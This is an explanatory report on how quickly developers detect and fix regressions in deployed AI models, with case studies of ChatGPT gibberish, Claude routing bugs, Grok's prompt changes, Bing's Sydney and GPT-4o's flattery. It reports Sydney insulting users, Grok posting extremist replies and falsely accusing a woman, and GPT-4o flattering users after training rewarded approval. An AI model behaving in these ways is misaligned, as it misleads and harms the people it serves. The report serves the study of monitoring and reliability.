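# Visible symptoms and time to detection when AI model updates go wrong

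## What counts as onset, detection and fix, and what makes a symptom easy to see?

A regression is a change by the developer that makes a deployed AI model or product behave worse. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT answered users' ordinary questions with nonsense, and OpenAI acknowledged the fault that evening in a public log, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). On 5 August 2025, a routing fault began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The fault lasted a month, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

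Anyone could see that the ChatGPT answers were broken, whereas a misrouted request returned an ordinary-looking answer of lower quality. This may explain the difference in time. Testing the idea on more cases first requires defining what a developer can break, when to start and stop timing, and what "easy to see" means.

### Parts that can change under one name

A name such as Claude Sonnet 4 covers a good deal more than one trained model. The developer can alter at least six parts without renaming anything:

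- The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and further training changes them.
- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message.
- The harness is the software around the model that manages its context (the text it has in view), its tools and its settings.
- Token sampling is the step that picks the next token, a word or piece of a word, at random from the probabilities the model has computed.
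- Routing is the choice of which servers answer a given request.
- The hardware is the chips that do the arithmetic, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds from different makers, each with its own optimisations.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes two parts of Microsoft's serving system that ordinary users don't see. A load balancer directs requests according to each server's health and spare capacity, and an inference engine loads the weights, runs the request and manages the sampling settings.

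Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes of the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code, a programming assistant: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line that capped the length of its replies. The models kept their names throughout, and programmers who used them directly through Anthropic's API noticed no problems because nothing had changed there. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the software around the models was to blame, not the models themselves. A test of the model alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

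Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning level to shorten long waits. The change still counts as a regression, because users got worse answers and the company later called it the wrong tradeoff. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) classifies such cases as deliberate faults without malice. These are generally trade-offs, and developers often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

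### The incident clock

Reliability engineers time an incident by stages. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses detection, triage (finding the responsible team), diagnosis and mitigation. That works well for an outage, where nobody disputes that the service is down. When an assistant still answers but its answers are worse, timing the incident requires a few more points. The table lists eight, with the day each occurs in an invented incident where a developer installs faster sampling code on day 0 and some answers get worse.

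| Point | Meaning | Invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The faulty change first reaches users, or first takes effect in training where there are no users | Day 0 |
| First user report | Someone outside the company complains of the symptom where the developer could read it | Day 10 |
| Detection | The developer recognises that something is wrong, whether or not it knows the cause | Day 12 |
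| Mitigation | A partial measure reduces the harm while the cause remains | Day 13 |
| Public acknowledgement | The developer tells users that there is a problem | Day 14 |
| Diagnosis | The developer finds the cause | Day 16 |
| Fix | A change or rollback removes the cause | Day 18 |
| End of rollout | The fix has reached every server and platform | Day 27 |

This developer could truthfully report a time to detection of two days, counting from the first complaint, or twelve, counting from onset. It could also truthfully report a time to fix of four days (from acknowledgement), six (from detection), eighteen (from onset) or twenty-seven (from onset to the end of the rollout), a nearly sevenfold range. In this comparison, time to detection runs from onset to detection, and time to fix runs from onset to the fix. The rollout is listed separately where the developer has published a figure for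 it.

Published definitions differ in this way. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Martin Check of Microsoft's Azure cloud service counts time from when the impact first becomes visible to customers. GitLab (2023), a maker of tools for software teams, counts from when the service begins to degrade or its metrics leave their normal range. The choice hardly matters for a crash, but it matters a lot for a fault that users are slow to see, because counting from visible impact leaves out part of the delay before detection. If users never saw the fault, the count would never start.

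The word "fix" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either mitigation or full recovery. Check's "time to fix" ends when the responder has mitigated the issue. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* separates mitigation, after which the system "may still be degraded in some way", from full recovery. For example, a developer that moves half its traffic off a faulty server has mitigated the fault without repairing it.

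The points also do not always occur in the table's order. Anthropic deployed its fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September 2025, publicly described the fault on 9 September in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and finished the rollout on 18 September.

Detection is harder to date than onset or fix. Users were complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened its investigation only late in the month. Until someone at the company takes a complaint as a sign of a fault, it counts as a first user report rather than a detection. When a change is deliberate, the developer knows about it from the start, so detection is the moment the developer accepts that the change did harm. If the developer gives no date for that moment, the date of its public acknowledgement is the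 latest possible detection date.

### What salience consists of

In an ordinary outage, errors pile up and a monitor alerts an engineer, but bad text often triggers no alert. Chen and colleagues class 14.5% of the serious incidents they examined at Microsoft as "invalid inference", meaning the model runs and the service returns no error, but the output is bad. Users often find these incidents first. Across all the generative AI incidents in the study, people reported 38.3%, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Some of that gap reflects the immaturity of the AI services, 45.9% of which were still in development or preview.

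Ranganathan and colleagues report a more encouraging figure from later data at the same company, where monitors caught about 74% of 156 serious incidents. But about the same share of those incidents produced a plain server error, which is easy for monitors to catch. According to the O'Reilly chapter, detection at Azure took ten times as long when customers found an outage before the monitors did. So detecting faults in the text itself depends heavily on what users can see.

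A symptom's salience is how easily an ordinary user can tell from one affected response that the system is at fault. It has to be judged from the symptom alone, not from how long detection took. If slow detection counted as evidence of low salience, the claim that less salient symptoms take longer to detect would be true by definition. Four questions make this judgement possible.

One response is enough to show a regression if a healthy assistant would almost never produce it, so a paragraph of non-words is very good evidence. One wrong sum or one clumsy piece of code is poor evidence, because assistants choose their words partly at random and make mistakes even when they are working normally.

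A symptom is harder to see when the user needs a comparison to notice it. Some answers look poor only beside a rival model's answer or last month's answer to the same question, and few people keep last month's answers. After the change to the reasoning default, users told Anthropic that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They were comparing it with their memory of how it used to perform, and memory is unreliable for that comparison.

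Faults get reported fastest when users blame the company, but users may not do so at once, even when the output is nonsense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a user who wrote "I think I broke it?!" In an experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered an AI that had lost its logical consistency and recommended a chaotic way to write a paper. 89% judged the behaviour bad, but they blamed the user and the programmer less than in any other scenario. Many said they would stop using the model and find another, and others suggested different prompts, neither of which sends the developer a report. Among people attached to companion chatbots, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) distinguishes those who blame the platform's updates from those who conclude that the companion itself has become someone different.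 The second group tends to accept the change instead of trying to undo it.

A symptom is easier to see when a screenshot is enough to show it. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT users posted screenshots of its nonsensical replies, and a stranger could judge those at a glance. A screenshot of mediocre code proves little without the task, the surrounding files and some idea of what the assistant would have written a month earlier.

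The answers usually agree, but they can differ. For example, extravagant flattery is easy to show in a screenshot, but the person being flattered may see no reason to complain.

Exposure, the share of requests or users that the fault affects, is separate from how easy the symptom is to see. An obvious symptom can be rare. In late August 2025, a different fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers from Claude, and Anthropic said only a small subset of users might have seen them. Exposure can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by requests or by users. Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

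Repeated use explains some of this. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of hitting the fault, a user who sent 100 requests would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of hitting it at least once. The actual risk was not independent, because Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other. Slow detection might therefore come from low exposure, low salience or both, and a single "visibility" score would not distinguish between them.

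### Three classes of symptom

Some symptoms are obvious in one response. Nonsense text belongs here, and so do stray Thai characters in an English answer.

Other symptoms are apparent only across many responses, because any single bad answer could be due to chance. The cap on Claude Code's replies was one such case. When Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a drop of 3%, which nobody could see in a single answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a clearer example from a study by Pandey, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A given user could in principle have received only correct answers.

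A symptomless failure changes nothing a user would notice in ordinary use, however many responses they read. For example, if a filter stopped blocking a rare kind of dangerous request, people who never make such requests would see no difference.

These classes are a working scheme for this comparison, not an established standard. The closest existing scheme is in *FailureAtlas* (2026), which divides failures into "loud" and "silent" by whether ordinary monitoring catches them. Under that scheme, nonsense returned with a normal status code would count as silent, though any reader would spot it. Avižienis and colleagues similarly classify failures by whether the system signals them to the user and, separately, by whether all users perceive them the same way.

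Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, give more weight to what users experience. They define a "gray failure" as a fault that an application or user experiences while the system's monitor reports good health. Both of the visible classes can fit that definition, so it cannot tell them apart. If neither the user nor the monitor observes a problem, they don't count a failure. This is reasonable enough for a data-centre network, but here it would exclude failures without symptoms.

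Assistants also add a difficulty that networks lack, because their fluent output can make a faulty system look healthy to the human observer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one running agent system, calls such faults "fail-plausible". The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Evaluation Blindness* lists four concurrent papers on silent failures in deployed language models, finds that none formally defines the property they share, and proposes its own definition.

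### Rules for dates

This report gives priority to the developer's own dates, because the developer holds the deployment records and outsiders see only symptoms. But the developer also has a reputation to protect, and outsiders can rarely check its account of when it noticed a fault.

Where sources disagree, the figure is a range. Anthropic's own accounts of one sampling bug differ. Its status notice dates the bug from 26 August to 5 September 2025. Its postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the faulty deployment, and 4 September for the rollback on the model Haiku 3.5, so the range is nine to eleven days. For the nonsense incident, OpenAI logged ChatGPT as normal at 07:14 on 21 February, while Gizmodo gave the time of resolution as 11:14 a.m. Eastern. These times are nine hours apart, because OpenAI's log is evidently in Universal Time: its 11:40 p.m. entry matches the 3:40 p.m. Pacific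 that VentureBeat reported.

This report gives only the date of an event when the hour is unknown. Anthropic added the cap on Claude Code's replies on 16 April 2026 and removed it on 20 April, so it could have lasted anywhere from just over three days to just under five. Giving the duration as 96 hours would be too precise. This uncertainty is considerable for a fault that lasted a weekend, though trivial for one that lasted a month.

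For a related reason, this report doesn't average the cases. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, Davidovič used simulations to show that mean times to recovery and mitigation are poor guides to trends in production incidents. The cases here are fewer, come from several companies and have less exact dates, so this report gives each case's figure separately.

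## How quickly were the most obvious failures caught?

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT produced text that was obviously broken. In one reply, which a user posted on Reddit and 404 Media reprinted, it wrote of "any medical today to the field of data". OpenAI learned of the fault within hours, as we would expect if visible symptoms lead to quick detection, but the repair took longer.

### ChatGPT's nonsense

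A language model handles text as numbers, one for each token. OpenAI (2024) traced the nonsense to the step where the model picks the next number. An optimisation had introduced a bug in the inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, and the kernels returned wrong results on certain chip configurations. The model then chose slightly wrong numbers, which can stand for unrelated words because tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have related meanings.

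Each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it uses to pick the next, so the errors probably compounded. That fits what people saw. A Reddit user quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* described replies that would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense". Other replies mixed English with Spanish, or repeated a phrase until it filled the screen. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT shortly devolved into an AI mess* describes a less blatant reply, whose jargon and correct sentence structure made it resemble an answer until one read it closely. The reader still needed only that one reply to see the fault.

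Neither OpenAI's log nor its postmortem includes the hour the fault began. VentureBeat and a report from San Francisco in Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) both put the first nonsense on Tuesday afternoon. OpenAI's first log entry came at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time (3:40 p.m. Pacific). OpenAI therefore acknowledged the fault less than four hours after it began if "afternoon" means Pacific time, or less than seven hours after if it means Eastern time.

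OpenAI marked the issue as identified seven minutes after that first entry. That is implausibly fast for diagnosing a kernel bug, so engineers had probably started work before anyone updated the status page. At 7:59 p.m. Eastern, OpenAI changed the status to "monitoring", which on most status pages follows an attempted fix.

The end of the incident is harder to date. OpenAI's log puts it about 7.5 hours after the first entry, while Gizmodo's time of 11:14 a.m. Eastern puts it about 16.5 hours after. The time in the log corresponds to 11:14 p.m. Pacific on Tuesday, which someone may have misread as 11:14 a.m. Eastern. But Gizmodo also saw complaints still arriving early on Wednesday, though it had no trouble itself that morning, and ChatGPT's account on X did not announce that the service "should be back" until 10:30 a.m. Pacific. The safest estimate is 7.5 to 16.5 hours from acknowledgement,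 plus the few unrecorded hours before it.

So OpenAI needed at most a few hours to recognise the fault and, on either figure, longer to repair it. Engineers can tell from gibberish that something is wrong, but not where, because damaged weights, a bad sampling setting and a faulty kernel can all produce it. Once they have found the cause, they still have to replace the faulty software on every affected machine, which takes as long for an absurd symptom as for a subtle one. An absurd symptom does make the repair easier to check, because an engineer only has to read a few replies.

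OpenAI's own checks missed the fault, which is odd given how visible it was. Agnew, a University of Washington researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that the episode called such checks into question, since a small update could be "noticeably broken" and still pass all of them. The hardware may be part of the reason, because the kernels failed only in certain configurations and a test on other machines would have shown normal text.

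Gibberish may not always disappear within a day, either. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that the chatbot Grok gave gibberish replies in August 2026, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. The entry is dated 20 August and describes the bug as resolved. But a vendor's blog post, Basenor's *Grok in August 2026* (2026), dates the earliest signs to 19 August and further user reports to 24 August. If one fault caused both the early signs and the later reports, it lasted about five days. The evidence is thin because the OECD's summary is machine-written and the two dates could equally belong to separate faults.

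### Two bad prompts at xAI

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users tag it under a post on Musk's social network X, so strangers can see its mistakes as they happen. On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked it for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that Grok gave the statistics and then began discussing attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about another player's salary.

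xAI later published the hour of onset. At about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May, it said, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. (California was on daylight time in May, so the local hour may have been 3:15 or 4:15.) xAI gave no reason for the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

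These accounts don't give the hour of the reversal. 404 Media wrote that the behaviour lasted "a few hours" on the Wednesday, and Platformer wrote that it stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. It began and ended on the same day, so it lasted less than 21 hours, and much less by both outlets' accounts. Someone at xAI had presumably noticed by the time it stopped, but the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and explained itself only late on Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), which quotes the explanation, appeared about 42 hours after the change. Dating detection by the company's statement would make xAI look several times slower to notice the problem than it was.

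The type of fault probably explains the quick repair better than the symptom does. A developer can undo a prompt change by restoring the earlier text, without retraining the model or writing new serving code. The faulty instruction was also specific to the subject Grok kept raising, which would have made the prompt an obvious place to look.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to code upstream of the bot inserted deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific on 8 July, or 6 p.m. Eastern, consistent with KION's report of "Tuesday evening".

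KION lists several of the old instructions, including one telling Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another telling it to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that Grok then mirrored the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. How badly it behaved therefore depended partly on what people wrote to it, and its replies to mild posts may have looked ordinary.

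One thread from that day contained both an obvious fault and a subtle one. Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot, tagged an X account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. Any reader could see that the reply was hateful, but the false identification took some work to expose. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appeared to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods, and found that the tagged account appeared to have no connection with the woman. Readers might have accepted the same error as correct if Grok had made it politely.

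xAI recognised the problem within the 16 hours, since it switched the bot off at the end of them. By 6:08 p.m. Pacific on 8 July, when Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) appeared, it had also acknowledged the posts in public. It thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify such problems quickly. The thanks were flattering to xAI too, but they suggest that users raised the alarm.

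The timing of the repair is less certain. Switching off the public bot only mitigated the problem, and users could still talk to Grok in a private tab. On Saturday 12 July, xAI announced that it had removed the deprecated code and rebuilt the system. The fix therefore came at least 16 hours and at most a little over four days after onset.

The 16-hour figure also depends on xAI's date for the onset, which some evidence calls into question. The Daily Dot reported that once one exchange had drawn attention, people began posting other strange Grok replies, some dating back to 5 July. If those came from the same fault, it lasted between two and a half and three and a half days. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok was much improved, so the replies could instead have come from that earlier update, or they could have been the odd answers that any chatbot sometimes gives. xAI's figure still takes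 priority, though outsiders can't confirm it. The older posts had been public on X for up to three days before they became part of the story, so being public did not guarantee that anyone would take them as signs of a fault.

### A training run that nobody was watching

The most offensive output in these cases came from a fault in a training run, and no customer ever used the model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way.

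Paid labelers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. From their choices a separate network, the reward model, learned to give any continuation y of a passage x a score r(x,y). Training then adjusted the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive number. The subtracted term, called the KL penalty, grows as the model in training gives more probability to text that was unlikely under the original model, so it keeps the output close to normal English. A sample from a model trained without the penalty contains the words "easily easily easily!"

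When someone on the team reorganised the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text. The likeliest reason is that reversing the whole of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for moving away from normal English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the two reversals of that term cancelled out. In effect the model was maximising

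−r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

It still had to write natural English, and it now had to write whatever the labelers liked least.

The formula for the best possible model shows how strong this effect can be. With the correct signs, the model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)·e^(r/β), and with the reward reversed, this becomes ρ(y|x)·e^(−r/β). Suppose β is 1 and two equally fluent continuations are equally likely under the original model, but the pleasant one scores +1 and the unpleasant one −3. Correct training would favour the pleasant one by e⁴, or about 55 to 1, while reversed training would favour the unpleasant one by the same ratio.

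"Least liked" meant sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text, because the labelers had instructions to treat such text as strongly negative and never choose it, however cheerful it was. A rule meant to keep this text out therefore made it the model's target, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

Any of the researchers would have recognised the failure from a single sample, but they were asleep and found it only after the run ended. They don't report how long the run lasted.

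OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line, would have let any labeler halt the training. That remedy makes sense only if labelers were reading the output during the run. But their task was to choose one of four continuations. If all four were explicit, a labeler could pick the least bad, and the system would record an ordinary choice. When labels were collected during training, OpenAI put the usual delay between generating a sample and getting its label back at about 30 minutes. If labelers had been able to stop the run, detection might have taken little longer than that.

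The repair was presumably trivial by comparison. Correcting a sign takes moments, although the researchers would have had to run the training again.

### Bing's early complaints

A hostile Microsoft chatbot went unrecognised for far longer. In late 2022, the company was testing an early version of its Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India and reportedly also in Indonesia, according to Digital Trends. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a tester in India started a thread on a Microsoft support forum about the bot's rudeness. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023), a post named after the thread, quotes the bot as writing "You are either ignorant or stubborn" and "I do not need or want your feedback".

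Other users on the forum had seen similar behavior. In Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, one user reports that the bot called her "irrelevant and doomed", and another writes that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. A Microsoft customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it concerned a Bing issue.

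Microsoft released the chatbot to a larger but still limited group of users in February 2023, and newspapers soon reported its hostility. On 15 February, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the journalist Kevin Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", Fortune (2023) reported. Scott may well be right about the lab, but a tester had discovered them outside it 84 days earlier. The old thread drew public attention only in February, when Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic found it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

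About twelve weeks passed between the first dated complaint about Bing's chatbot and clear evidence that senior staff knew of the problem. They may have known sooner, but Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said he had been unaware of early testers' problems and that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". The case is not strictly a regression, because no earlier version of the chatbot had worked better, but it is still evidence of how quickly an obvious symptom reaches a developer.

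A small audience is the natural explanation. If each person who encounters a fault has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18% with 20 such people (1 − 0.99²⁰) and above 99.9% with 1,000. Microsoft later found that the bot turned hostile mostly in long conversations, so if its trial was small, few testers would have seen the behaviour.

Testers did complain in writing on Microsoft's own forum, and a Microsoft representative answered, but apparently did not know what the report was about. The complaint may also have been easy to misjudge. Windows Central notes that the tester swore at the bot and threatened it as the exchange went on, so a reader could have taken the thread for a quarrel that the tester had helped to start, whereas ChatGPT's gibberish could not be misread that way.

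Audience size still matters when some complaints get lost. If each affected person still has a 1% chance of reporting the fault, but only one report in a hundred reaches someone who can act on it, then 1,000 affected people give about a 10% chance that any report gets through (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), while 100,000 make it nearly certain. These figures are invented and assume that people report independently, which they don't once a screenshot spreads. But they illustrate how a large audience can make up for a poor reporting channel, which a small trial can't rely on.

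*Bing Unbound* reports that within a week and a half of the release, Microsoft had explained that long sessions confused the model and had limited users to five inputs per session and 50 sessions a day. The company soon relaxed the limits to six and 60. The following week, Fortune (2023) reported that Jordi Ribas, who was in charge of Bing, had written of "a tone that we did not intend". The limits mitigated the problem by keeping most users away from the long conversations that triggered it, but the model itself could still be hostile.

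Microsoft might have learned of the problem in November, without recruiting more testers, if the representative who answered the thread had known that the trial existed and whom to tell.

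## Why did it take days to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but withdrew the new version because it flattered people too heavily. OpenAI took about three days to accept that something was wrong, though it had recognised ChatGPT's earlier gibberish within hours. Unlike gibberish, agreement appeals to many people, and OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the new version and to decide whether to release it.

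### From rollout to rollback

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users, flatters them or validates their views when an honest answer would not. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It then watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users had the older version by late Tuesday.

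OpenAI gives dates but not hours, so we can say only that detection took between two and four days and that the rollback began between three and five days after onset. Most of the delay came before detection, whereas in the gibberish incident most of it came after.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have noticed sooner. On Friday he announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Decoder's report on the rollout quoted him as admitting that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promising a fix. But The Decoder wrote that the model "still" did so, which suggests that Altman meant an existing tendency rather than a new fault.

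### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT update to imitate ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. The GPT-2 experiment also used reinforcement learning, but OpenAI scores ChatGPT's responses with several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

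The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what that signal measures.

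Changes that pass separately can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.30 points above a flattering one. Adding the thumbs reward shifts the gap by 0.20 points towards the flattering answer, and another change shifts it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.10 or 0.15 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

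Training can turn such small leads into large differences in behaviour. Under the formula from the GPT-2 experiment, with β at 0.05 and both answers equally likely beforehand, the model would favour the candid answer by about 7 to 1 with the thumbs reward alone, but the flattering answer by nearly 3 to 1 once the other change was added. Someone who tested each change separately would see a mostly candid model both times.

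OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

It is unclear how new this use of thumbs data was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on the data this way before, despite collecting it for years. But OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such feedback as an ordinary part of training. The new element may have been a separate reward based on this feedback, or just a larger weight on it.

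### What the checks measured

Before launch, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, whereas flattery affects people with no bad intentions. No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

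OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users receive a new version and the company compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some expert testers disagreed. OpenAI wrote that they had talked with the model and found its behaviour "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The Times account is less favourable to the company. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, to discuss the sycophancy.

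If the employees are right, some of OpenAI's own testers had identified the symptom before the general release, and the three days to detection were the time the company took to accept their judgement.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. There was a case for launching at the time, since the testers who had doubts had only an impression, while the A/B test provided numbers from real users, and a company that stopped every release someone found odd would release very little. But the A/B test was poor evidence of whether the model flattered users. Training had rewarded the model for winning users' approval, and the test measured that same approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The testers' judgement did not depend on that approval, so their doubts deserved more weight than the number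 of testers suggested.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments published since then support the idea that satisfaction scores can rise as answers get worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined a quarrel in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

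Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, or 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They also said they were about 13% more likely to use the model again in the two experiments for which the study gives a percentage. The sycophantic replies raised participants' ratings of how right they had been by 25% to 62%, and made them 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", so they had no reason to complain.

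The comparison probably exaggerates the preference for flattery, because the other chatbot in the live experiment was told to disapprove. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, its instructions were to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot, without labels and in random order, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to cite feeling understood and ease of conversation, while those who chose the challenging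 version more often cited objective advice.

The same researchers' three-week experiment, with 1,364 people, bears on OpenAI's proposed remedy. The company blamed "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. But participants with the sycophantic chatbot kept finding their conversations more helpful than the neutral chatbot's users did, and increasingly felt that it understood them. They were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. Ratings of the chatbot would not have revealed this, even over several weeks. Three weeks is short, though, for a product that people use for years.

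More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. They did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. The version told to put accuracy first scored 0.47 to 0.64 points lower than the other three on a five-point satisfaction scale. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. The design can't separate a dislike of disagreement from a dislike of the accuracy-first version's tone.

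Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then declined. They collected 1,003 valid questionnaires about replies to people in conflicts. The replies had five levels of validation, from critical to effusive.

This could explain how HH did well in testing and then drew public complaints. Its typical replies may have been agreeable enough to please most people, while its worst were ridiculous. Or the people who complained may have been a minority, and an average rating would hide their dislike. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, but those may not have been most users. OpenAI hasn't published its ratings from the days after launch, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

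### Why a weekend was enough

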